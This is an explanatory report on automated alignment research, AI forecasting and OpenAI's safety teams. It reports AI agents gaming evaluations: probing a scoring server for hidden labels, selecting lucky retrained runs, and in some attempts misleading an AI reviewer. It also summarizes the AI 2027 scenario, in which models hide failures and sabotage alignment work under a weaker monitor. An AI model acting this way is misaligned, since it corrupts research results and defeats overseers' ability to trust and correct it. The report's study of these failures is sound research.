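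Much therefore depends on how well people can check alignment research. Leike told Wiblin that "evaluation is easier than generation for a lot of tasks that we care about", and he counted alignment research among them. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he acknowledged exceptions, such as encrypted messages, which are much easier to write than to break. But he said the rule holds for academic research.

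In a 2022 post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike proposed building a minimal AI alignment researcher. One commenter replied, "Evaluation is not actually easier than generation, when Goodhart is the main problem". Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. If developers reward an AI for research that reviewers find promising, they also reward it for research that fools the reviewers.

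Aaron Scher made a related point in *Note on something from the superalignment section*, which discusses Aschenbrenner's essays. He suspected that people feel confident about judging papers because they remember spotting bad ones, but separating bad papers from the rest is not enough. He called the claim that evaluation is easier largely unsubstantiated as a basis for automating alignment.

Even if Leike's rule is true, it may not be enough. Finding a subtle flaw in an alignment method may be easier than inventing the method but still too hard for the people who have to approve it. The plan needs reviewers who catch the mistakes that matter, whether or not they could have done the research themselves.

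### Nine agents on the weak-to-strong problem

Anthropic's researchers began with a problem that largely avoids this dispute, because a computer can score the results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike and Kirchner, asked AI agents to find better ways of training a strong model on a weak model's labels. They scored each method by its performance gap recovered (PGR), the measure from the 2023 paper.

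The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an isolated workspace where it could propose ideas, write code, train models and analyze results. The agents shared findings on a forum and could download one another's code. They had no access to the correct labels, but could send their predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR.

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with about half a billion parameters, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about four billion. The researchers chose small models so that each training run would take less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies was better, much like the reward modeling task on which OpenAI's methods had done worst.

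Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 within five days. The nine agents worked a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents did better when each began with a different, deliberately vague research direction, such as interpretability or reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, though they still reached nearly three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). They did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow of planning, coding and testing, because they then ran full experiments before using a small test to check whether an idea made sense.

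The table shows the five methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail, with the best human result for comparison.

| What the method does with the weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|
| Compares them with a signal inside the strong model, then trains the model to be consistent | 0.93 |
| Estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each example and corrects the labels | 0.78 |
| Keeps the half that best fit how the strong model groups similar examples | 0.75 |
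| Trains on the supervisor's most confident half first, then on everything | 0.68 |
| Trusts labels less on examples from which the student learns little | 0.62 |
| Best method tuned by the two researchers | 0.23 |

The method that scored 0.68 is simple and resembles one the two researchers had tuned, which trains only on confident weak labels. The low human score may therefore reflect how few variations they tried as much as how hard the problem was. The agents could also invent new methods, while the researchers had only adapted old ones. The comparison is good evidence that agents can search cheaply through many ideas, but weaker evidence that they are better researchers.

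### How the best described method works

The method that scored 0.93 first shows the strong model each pair of replies in both orders and trains a probe on the model's internal values to find a direction that gives consistent answers. This step needs no labels, but it doesn't determine which end of the direction means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels.

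The method then compares the probe's answer with the weak label on every training example. It gives the example a large weight if they agree and a very small one if they disagree. The student trains once on a sample that favors examples with large weights.

In the last stage, the method makes small random changes to the student's weights and moves them in whichever direction scores better. The score for one pair of replies is:

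score = (1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|

Here p is the probability the student gives to reply A being better when A comes first, and q is the probability it gives to reply B being better when B comes first. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, the two answers nearly agree, and the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A student that always favors the first reply might give 0.9 both times, and would score 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

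The method repeats all this with 16 random starting points and averages the resulting models' answers, leaving out the most extreme.

The score in the last stage doesn't use weak labels. It rewards confident, consistent answers whether or not they are right, so a student that always preferred the longer reply could also score well. Like the 2023 confidence loss, the method works if the strong model already tends toward the right answers, but people might not be able to tell whether a superhuman model does.

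### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise their PGR without solving the problem that none of the researchers had predicted. On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it could ignore the weak supervisor. On coding problems, the student was supposed to judge whether a program was correct, but agents wrote tests and ran the program instead. They also worked out which programs came from the same AI model and which of those groups contained more correct programs.

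Some agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server by submitting the same predictions twice with one answer changed. The higher PGR showed which answer was right. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. One agent also trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, kept the one that scored highest by chance, and used it to train the next generation.

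The researchers kept patching the scoring system, but the agents found new ways to game it. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic said the researchers had detected and disqualified entries that gamed the score. But the 0.97 is probably still too high, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and see the scores before choosing what to try next. Even without gaming, their search could drift toward methods that happened to suit the test questions.

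### Other data and a production model

For a fairer test, Wen and colleagues applied two methods from the chat task to math and coding data that the agents had not used to develop them, adjusting the settings but not the methods themselves. The agents' best method worked on both, with a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the best human score. The other method reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on coding. It relied on the strong model's own untrained judgments, which were much less accurate for code.

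The researchers also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance. They traced the failure to the model's initial preferences between replies, which were too weak to correct the labels. They suspected that a better way of asking for those preferences, such as letting the model reason first, might help.

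Anthropic said the trial had used the agents' most effective method. But Wen and colleagues identify the method used as the label-correcting one that scored 0.78, so the trial doesn't show how the best method would do. The result is still discouraging for the plan. The trial was the study's only test on a production model, and its data were human comparisons of chat replies, as in OpenAI's weakest 2023 results.

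### Ten alignment failures

PGR does not measure how safely a model behaves. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work directly on model behavior. The researchers chose ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief).

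For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to train a small open model with two to seven billion parameters, and each attempt got about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The researchers barred them from copying answers from a stronger model or using benchmark questions as training data.

The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. On each, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered:

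share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results, so an agent could not score well by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the others. If a method closes 50 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 5 percent on a third, the ordinary average is 35 percent but the geometric mean is 23 percent.

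For all ten failures, the agents' best method also improved a benchmark the agents had never worked on. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and to almost all of the automated audits. But the remaining problems were often large. In one sycophancy run, the best method closed 26 percent of the gap.

The researchers needed several benchmarks because agents given only one could learn to beat it without fixing the problem it was supposed to measure. When agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is reading, their best method closed 71 percent of the gap. The same method closed only 2 percent of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark, and on a third it lowered the model's score by an amount equal to 12 percent of the gap.

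Some of the safety gains also came with a loss of ability. The trained models followed instructions less well in all ten cases, and in five of them scores fell by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The check for lost ability rejected a method only if the drop exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points, so it ruled out a collapse but allowed substantial losses.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers to propose training methods. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen's team then implemented the ideas and scored them on the same benchmarks.

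The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the graphics processors, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers. But Chen and colleagues "do not treat this as a direct comparison", because the humans never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them.

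That caveat matters because on three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for lost ability, while an agent whose first attempt failed this way could learn from the result and try again. The agents' figure was also the highest of about 150 scored attempts, so part of their lead was probably luck. Chen and colleagues added that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas.

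The agents did about equally well in 30 runs where they started from a human idea, which they were free to abandon later, and in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. So they did not need a person to suggest a method.

The agents still relied heavily on earlier human work. Before every run, other agents had read and summarized the research literature, and 98 percent of the methods proposed for sycophancy followed the approach of one 2023 paper. In a single test without the summary, the agents closed 21 percent of the gap, down from 29 percent.

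Cheating was less common than the April study might suggest. The researchers found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually because an agent had retrained the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In eight attempts, an agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved each method. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a confirmed attempt to cheat, but they warned that an agent more determined to get a high score could tamper with the evaluation or hide what it was doing.

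They also had a slightly weaker model help align a stronger one, which is closer to the handovers in the 2023 plan. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version reached 65 percent on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model.

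This is more encouraging than the April trial on Sonnet 4, although Sonnet 5 was working toward the same kind of audit that produced the final score. The early version had already had some training on alignment data, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive a lot more reinforcement learning. Because the two models were close in ability, we can learn little from the trial about supervising a model far more capable than its supervisor.

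### The same model on open research questions

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles its training data.

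Each agent had six days to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, with $3,000 to spend on using Claude and separate funds for graphics processors. Researchers who had spent months on the same questions for the original papers then reviewed the results. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems with rented processors and ran hundreds of experiments without help. People had to repair one fault in the software that ran the agents, and later extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. Most collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

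The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents dropped these hypotheses after small tests on artificial or handpicked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting the change in data, failed, and concluded that the model's internal values contained no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

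Both agents could ask AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over with a new approach. They finished with more than half of their Claude budget unspent.

The AI reviewers recognized weaknesses that the agents could not fix, which fits Leike's claim that checking research is easier than producing it. But Kirgis and colleagues pointed out that both papers were bad, so the reviewers might have rejected anything. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. The papers were so poor that the human reviewers had an easy job too, so reviewing them could not test Scher's worry about telling good research from research that only looks good.

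The study is small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of its authors are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence, and they acknowledged that this could have affected their design and interpretation. They repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software and saw most of the same failures. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model.

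It is still the best available check on the Anthropic results, because the August study also used Opus 4.8. In that study, an agent always got feedback on whether its latest attempt had helped, and it could make hundreds more. In the NeurIPS experiments, the agent had to judge for itself whether an idea had failed or the test had been too small, and it did this badly.

### Alignment problems without a score

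The two Anthropic studies show that agents can already find useful methods quickly and cheaply for alignment problems that have a good automatic score. People still have to choose the scores and look for cheating. Chen and colleagues' single-benchmark test shows that the choice of score matters a lot, since the agents' methods were only as general as the benchmarks they worked on. This reliance on benchmarks also limits what agents can do about a new kind of misbehavior, because nobody will have written a benchmark for it yet.

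Leike hopes to make more of alignment research measurable. In *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that researchers can already measure weak-to-strong generalization with PGR and the alignment of current models with automated audits. For other areas, he suggested writing detailed grading rules and refining them until they were hard to game. He thought agents could make up for poor judgment by trying many ideas and replicating the most interesting results.

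Repeating an experiment can show that a result wasn't luck, but it can't show that the experiment measured the right thing. One reader of the essay worried that copies of the same model would share blind spots, so a thousand of them might all miss the same flaw, whereas human researchers working separately tend to make different mistakes and can correct one another. The reader added that judgment enters every part of a project, even the choice of what to plot, so people can't check each judgment separately.

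Anthropic suggested using better weak-to-strong methods to train agents to judge work that has no clear score, such as how well a model plans a research project. This would return the April study to the original aim of the 2023 experiment. But training such agents requires methods that work across many subjects and on production models, and the one production trial of the agents' methods found no clear gain.

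Anthropic's scalable oversight researchers spent a good part of 2025 on difficult tasks that have no clear right answer, but Leike wrote that "we haven't really made much progress". He counted automated alignment research among those tasks.

In 2023, Jan Leike described to Filan a test that uses deliberately planted flaws. Researchers could test his claim about checking research by planting such flaws in alignment research written by agents. The Anthropic studies did not need this test because they had scores, and the papers in the NeurIPS experiments were too weak for it.

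## What did the researchers who turned to forecasting and philosophy produce?

Daniel Kokotajlo and Richard Ngo both left OpenAI in 2024 to work outside the AI companies. There is no public evidence that either was on the Superalignment team. Gizmodo reported that Kokotajlo worked on OpenAI's governance team, and Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* reported that Ngo was a governance researcher under Miles Brundage. Ngo had an earlier link to the team through Jan Leike, with whom he had worked at Google DeepMind on early versions of RLHF, which they tried out on simulated robots.

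Since leaving, Kokotajlo has tried to predict when AI will automate its own development. Ngo thinks most such predictions are too poorly defined to be very useful, and is trying to work out what an intelligent agent is.

### How *AI 2027* works

Kokotajlo made his name as a forecaster in 2021, before he joined OpenAI, with a story about how AI would develop over the next five years. He later founded a small research group, the AI Futures Project, to write the sequel, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes how a fictional company called OpenBrain might build superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander made it more readable. They drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises in which hundreds of people had acted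 out how AI development might go.

Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. Each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely to come true. For example, ten independent steps that are each 90 percent likely have only a 35 percent chance of all happening. He thought the detail was still worth including because it makes forecasters commit to specific claims that others can check.

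The forecast starts with programming. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. If an AI succeeds at 80 percent of the programming tasks that take a person 15 minutes, its 80 percent time horizon is 15 minutes. This horizon had been doubling every few months. Kokotajlo and colleagues extended the trend until AI could do all of an AI company's coding, which happens in March 2027 in the story.

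After that, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The forecasters express this speedup as a multiplier, where 2 means that a company makes two months' worth of progress on its algorithms in one month. In the scenario, the multiplier is 1.9 at the end of 2026 and about 4 once coding is automated. It rises much less than OpenBrain's programming capacity because the company still needs compute to run experiments. Later in 2027, AI takes over the rest of the research too, and the multiplier reaches about 50.

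The alignment failure in the story begins with training that can reward only what people can check. OpenBrain's first important model, Agent-1, often tells researchers what they want to hear. In a few staged tests, it hides evidence that it failed a task. The company's alignment researchers can't tell whether the model has become honest or has only learned to be honest about things they can verify, and interpretability isn't good enough to settle the question.

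Each generation of models then helps to build the next. By the autumn of 2027, Agent-4 is doing research faster than anyone can follow, and OpenBrain relies on the weaker Agent-3 to monitor it. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 has been sabotaging alignment research and intends to make its successor loyal to itself. A committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In one ending, the company keeps using it, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company switches to models whose reasoning people can read, but a small group ends up in control of superintelligence.

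AI 2027 more or less describes the Superalignment team's plan failing at one of the handovers from one generation of AI to the next. OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, is only slightly ahead of a Chinese rival, so people run out of time to check each generation before relying on it.

### The dispute over the timelines model

The most detailed criticism of the forecast came in June 2025 from titotal, a physicist who blogs under that name. It concerned the shape of the curve. One version of the forecasters' model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10 percent less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then:

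time = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

where T is the length of the first doubling. However large n becomes, the total never passes 10 × T. If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months.

titotal objected that a curve like this largely decides the answer in advance. Suppose the horizon has to grow from 15 minutes to about four working years, which takes 15 doublings. With a first doubling of five months, that takes about 40 months. Now suppose AI could only do tasks that take a person about one second, so that it needed 25 doublings. The model gives about 46 months. AI that is a thousand times further behind arrives less than seven months later. With a steady doubling time of five months, the same change would delay the result by 50 months.

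titotal also argued that the curve had little evidence behind it and fitted past data badly, and that a graph the forecasters had shared did not match their own model.

Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted that the graph was wrong but defended the idea of an accelerating trend. Someone who can carry out a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month project, so later doublings may well be easier than earlier ones. An AI that could do tasks of any length as well as people would also have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. This is a good reason to expect the trend to speed up at some point, but it doesn't establish when, or whether each doubling should take 10 percent less time than the last or 2 percent less. The forecast depends heavily on that percentage.

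The scenario's dates did not come from the model alone. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing (the date by which he gave the event an even chance of happening). A flaw in the model therefore doesn't refute the scenario, but the model also supports it less than if the forecasters had built the model first and taken the dates from it. They published a replacement model on December 31, 2025.

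### How the forecast has fared

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They concluded that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The table shows some of the results.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
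|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over its closest rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65 percent figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 were about compute, which was mostly on schedule, and averaging all 15 gives 75 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who were grading their own forecasts, preferred to average by category, even though this lowered their score. They thought compute was a less important sign of progress than what the models could do.

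Time horizons are the hardest result to judge because the assessment depends on which curve they are compared with. They grew 1.04 times as fast as on the model's corrected curve, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the original, mistaken graph. Both figures are accurate, but people who relied on the original graph saw slower progress than they expected.

The prediction about how much AI speeds up research did worst. A member of the project, commenting on the blog Second Thoughts, explained that its very low score came mostly from the forecasters later deciding that AI had been helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed. They wrote *AI 2027* before METR published an experiment in which experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. Their estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for early 2025.

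A survey of Anthropic's technical staff was more favorable to their forecast. The median estimate was that AI doubled respondents' coding speed. But research also involves waiting for experiments to run. If coding takes half of a project and the rest takes as long as before, doubling coding speed makes the whole project only a third faster.

Lifland and Kokotajlo then applied the slower pace to the main prediction. In the scenario, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027, which starts 21 months after they published it. At 65 percent of the predicted speed, those 21 months become 32, and the transition runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

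Kokotajlo's own median for full coding automation was 2029, and Lifland's was the early 2030s. Both had moved later during 2025, but they moved earlier again in April 2026, when Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. In July they revised their estimate of the pace to "more like 75%", a new judgment that happens to match the average of all 15 predictions from February.

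These shifts are large for a few months and went in both directions, which suggests that nobody should rely much on a particular year. They are also what one would hope to see from forecasters who pay attention to the evidence. The most important part of *AI 2027*, the rapid transition, remains untested. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a critic bet that nothing particularly scary would happen by the end of that year and that AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself. Even Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that anyone could be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether the transition would begin in 2027.

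### Why Ngo left

Ngo had been at OpenAI since 2021. In the resignation message he shared in November 2024, he wrote that there was "no single main driver" of his decision, according to DatacenterDynamics. He said he still had many unanswered questions about the previous twelve months, which began with Altman's firing and return, and that these made it harder to trust that his work would do good in the long run. OpenAI's mission was to make AGI go well. He thought the company was on track to make AGI, but he and others had gradually realized how hard it was to help with the "go well" part.

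Transformer noted that Ngo had "really enjoyed" his time at OpenAI, and his message was not a general attack on the company. Ngo later said that distrust of OpenAI's leaders was a significant reason he left, but that bad safety policies were not, since he thought it was very hard to know which policies a company should adopt.

He gave an example of the disagreement over standards in an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu. When the non-disparagement clause became public, some people inside OpenAI argued that such terms were fairly normal for a hedge fund, and others answered that OpenAI wasn't trying to be one.

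In the same interview, Ngo was skeptical about dates for AGI. He compared setting them to asking someone in 1500 when the Industrial Revolution would come, before anyone knew what an industrial revolution was. He prefers to ask how long an AI can work at a human level, such as ten seconds, a day or a month. This is close to METR's time horizon, so his disagreement with Kokotajlo is partly about speed. Ngo expects a gradual rise over ten or fifteen years. He thinks people underestimate how hard it is to make AI robust, since a system running a company would have to cope with clever people trying to cheat it out of money.

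### Agents as coalitions

The standard theory of rational choice describes an agent as an expected-utility maximizer. The agent gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Many arguments about dangerous AI depend on the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent system will behave like this and use all its resources to pursue one fixed goal.

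Ngo thinks it is better to understand agents as coalitions of smaller agents. He set out the idea in *Coalitional agency*, a post he wrote while still at OpenAI, and developed it after he left. It rests on three assumptions:

- An agent's goals behave like smaller agents, or subagents, which know enough about their situation to protect their own interests.
- The agent also wants its goals to be simple and consistent, and this wish has to bargain with the goals themselves over how they change.
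- Outside pressure doesn't determine what the agent does, but it gives some goals a stronger bargaining position than others.

One of Ngo's examples is a medieval believer whose main goal is to get to heaven. Suppose the believer learns more and concludes that there are no souls and no heaven. An agent with a fixed utility function would have to keep acting on ever stranger guesses about what to do in case heaven existed after all. A sensible person would drop the goal or change it into a similar one, such as avoiding suffering in this life. Ngo's theory is meant to cover how goals change in this way, whereas expected-utility theory takes goals as given.

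He also thinks the theory describes people and institutions. He can predict some of his own behavior, such as putting off going to bed, by treating it as a conflict between parts of himself. The United States, for example, began as a coalition of states and has balanced their rights against central power ever since. The same pattern might appear inside AI models. Training a model toward one set of values sometimes makes it easier to bring out the opposite set, and Ngo compares this to political parties that adopt positions because their rivals oppose them. He calls the analogy loose for now.

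If he is right, an advanced AI might not end up with a single extreme goal, because subagents with other goals would resist. People might also be able to influence the bargaining among them. A subagent that shared human values could gain power over the others because it could warn people about them, even if it never did.

### A cake for Alice and Bob

Ngo's clearest argument against the standard theory concerns two agents who merge. Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and twice as much cake is exactly twice as good. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that, under plausible conditions, a merged agent that maximizes expected utility must maximize a weighted average of theirs:

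U = w × (Alice's share) + (1 − w) × (Bob's share)

No weight makes the merged agent prefer an even split. If w is 0.6, each slice is worth more when Alice gets it, so she gets the whole cake, and if w is 0.4, Bob does. If w is 0.5, the agent is indifferent between all splits, so the smallest incentive would decide it.

Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cake, but an expected-utility maximizer can never prefer a coin toss to both of its possible outcomes. The loser would also have a strong reason to break the agreement. And both have a reason to lie about what they want, because each can learn what the other wants only by asking.

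Ngo concludes that Alice and Bob should agree on a procedure for making decisions instead of merging their utilities. The procedure should be incentive-compatible, meaning that each does best by following it honestly. For example, one person cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. Unlike an agreement about one particular cake, a procedure can also deal with problems that neither foresaw.

He has sketched how such an agent might work internally. Subagents would bet against one another about what will happen, and the market prices would serve as the agent's beliefs. They would also bid for the right to carry out their plans, which would penalize them for exaggerating a plan's value. They would settle disagreements about values by voting, perhaps under a system in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote.

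### What other theorists replied

Several readers thought the cake example proved less than it seemed to. One pointed out that if Alice values cake in this way, she should be happy to trade her fair share for a 50% chance of slightly more than twice as much. She and Bob could agree to give all the cake to whichever of them was cheaper to supply, and both would expect to gain. The example also assumes that each extra piece of cake is worth as much as the last. If the second half of a cake is worth less to each of them than the first, a merged agent that weights them equally will split it evenly, and no new theory is needed.

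Ngo accepted these points but said the agreement fails once the bargaining is even slightly realistic. Both sides would exaggerate how hard it was to supply them, and the one who stopped getting cake would want to leave. He sees such problems, which standard theory treats as messy details, as evidence that the theory has left out something basic.

Another reader objected more generally that two AIs that merge should want an arrangement that neither could improve for itself without making the other worse off. Those are the arrangements that an expected-utility maximizer would choose, in some cases after an initial coin toss. Any other kind of merged agent would give up something that both AIs could have had. The argument is strong if the two AIs know each other's goals and can bind themselves to a deal. Ngo's theory is about agents that can do neither, so which theory applies depends on whether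 very capable AI systems will be able to. They might be much better than people at proving their intentions to each other, which would favor the standard theory.

Coalitions may also be unstable, since the subagents could pick a leader at random and turn into an ordinary maximizer. A defender can answer that countries that fall into dictatorship tend to be overtaken by countries that don't, but nobody has shown that the same is true of the parts of a mind.

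Ngo's assumptions have weak points too, and he listed several himself. Researchers still argue about whether AI models understand their own situation, so the claim that their parts do is even more speculative. Developers change a model's goals through training, whether or not the goals agree. He thinks advanced models could influence their training, for instance by choosing their own training data. Nothing outside a mind enforces a deal between its parts. He tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's promises can't expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now.

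After talking with Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician whose work had influenced the theory, Ngo concluded that he had mixed up two separate ideas. One is that a large agent has obligations to the agents that already exist within it. The other is that large agents grow by merging smaller ones, though they might instead create new subagents from the top down.

The theory is not yet mathematical. Garrabrant rejects the axiom of independence, one of the foundations of expected-utility theory. The axiom requires that if you prefer tea to coffee, you also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to one between coffee and water. Ngo would like to replace it but doesn't know with what. He also hasn't proved that agents bargaining over procedures would arrive at anything like his design, which uses markets, auctions and votes. *Hierarchical Agency*, a proposal for a related theory, requires that a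 group of agents itself count as an agent in the mathematics. This is hard to meet, because a vote that produces only a contract is not enough. Ngo tries to meet this requirement by treating the market's prices as the group's beliefs and the result of its votes as its goals, but this is still a sketch.

### Working without a laboratory

After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo could publish freely, which he thought researchers there were becoming less able to do. The company probably would not have released a story in which a business much like itself loses control of its AI.

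This disadvantage shows in his group's grading. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that no company had done a much larger training run than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but said they couldn't rule it out because companies were so secretive about compute. On how much AI speeds up research, the AI Futures Project wrote that "we really wish we had better estimates". AI companies can directly measure both the size of their training runs and how much AI speeds up their research. The speedup matters most to the forecast, because the speed of the transition depends on it.

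Ngo, by contrast, already had unusual freedom. Altman had recruited him personally and met him regularly, and Ngo told Hsu that he had faced few of the usual pressures to do particular kinds of research. He still wanted to get away from the subtler pressures of an institution. He said that even tenured professors tend to keep working on whatever earned them tenure. He hopes that on his own he can "think the unpublishable thoughts for long enough" to reach publishable ones.

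This fits his opinion of the Superalignment team's main experiment. He thought weak-to-strong generalization forced ideas about AI risk into the form of a standard machine learning paper, and he found it hard to see how even complete success would have led to much progress. In his view, that form makes researchers choose a precise formalism before they understand the problem, and they may choose the wrong one. But the same precision let other researchers repeat the team's experiment, find its weaknesses and improve its methods, which they can't yet do with coalitional agency.

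His work needs little compute, so losing access to it mattered less to him than it would have to an experimental researcher. He seems to miss having colleagues. He acknowledged that many researchers have stronger backgrounds than he does in machine learning theory and in economic models of groups, and he has asked for collaborators with strong mathematical skills. He will also need other people to test the idea. He hopes it will help interpretability researchers decide what to look for inside a neural network, and many of the people best placed to do this are employed by the companies that build the largest models.

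## Who does alignment research at OpenAI now?

Since closing the Superalignment team in May 2024, OpenAI has not announced another team with the same task. Researchers in several groups now do the alignment work. Mia Glaese, whom OpenAI made vice president of research and safety in July 2026, is the senior manager responsible for it. She was already head of alignment, according to Gizmodo. Saachi Jain runs the safety systems department under her. There is no public evidence that Glaese or Jain was on the Superalignment team, but some of its former members stayed at OpenAI and kept publishing.

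### Two years of reorganizations

John Schulman, the cofounder who took over alignment research from the team, left for Anthropic less than three months later. Miles Brundage resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI closed his AGI Readiness team, which had advised the company on how well it and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems, left in November. None of the three had been on the Superalignment team.

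The table lists the main safety bodies since then. Only some of them have done alignment research.

| Group | Task | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee | Oversees safety decisions for the board | Active since May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advised on preparing for AGI | OpenAI closed it in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Disputed | Existed from September 2024 to February 2026 |
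| Preparedness | Tests models for catastrophic risks | Began in 2023; its present status is disputed |
| Safety systems | Safety training, tests and safeguards | Has reported to Glaese since July 2026 |

The Safety and Security Committee reviews other people's work. Altman was a member when the board created it, so he helped oversee his own decisions as chief executive, but he left the committee that September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described a safety review that every model must pass before employees can use it, and another before release. The company wrote that the committee and an internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, "may" be involved in these decisions, so a model could apparently pass without either of them looking at it.

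The leaders of OpenAI's safety work have changed often. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from head of Preparedness to a job working on AI reasoning in July 2024, days before the senators wrote to Altman. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the role in 2025 and described himself as "an intern" on a healthcare team. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, left the company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Johannes Heidecke, who succeeded Weng at safety systems, was also leaving that month.

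### Did OpenAI close two more safety teams?

OpenAI describes Mission Alignment as a group that explained the company's mission. If that description is accurate, OpenAI lost no alignment research when it closed the group in February 2026. Some reports treat the group as the Superalignment team's replacement, including one in Gizmodo that said it "seems to have been the successor". The name may have caused some of the confusion, since "mission alignment" sounds like alignment research but can just mean keeping a company true to its mission. The group's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist and resigned in July.

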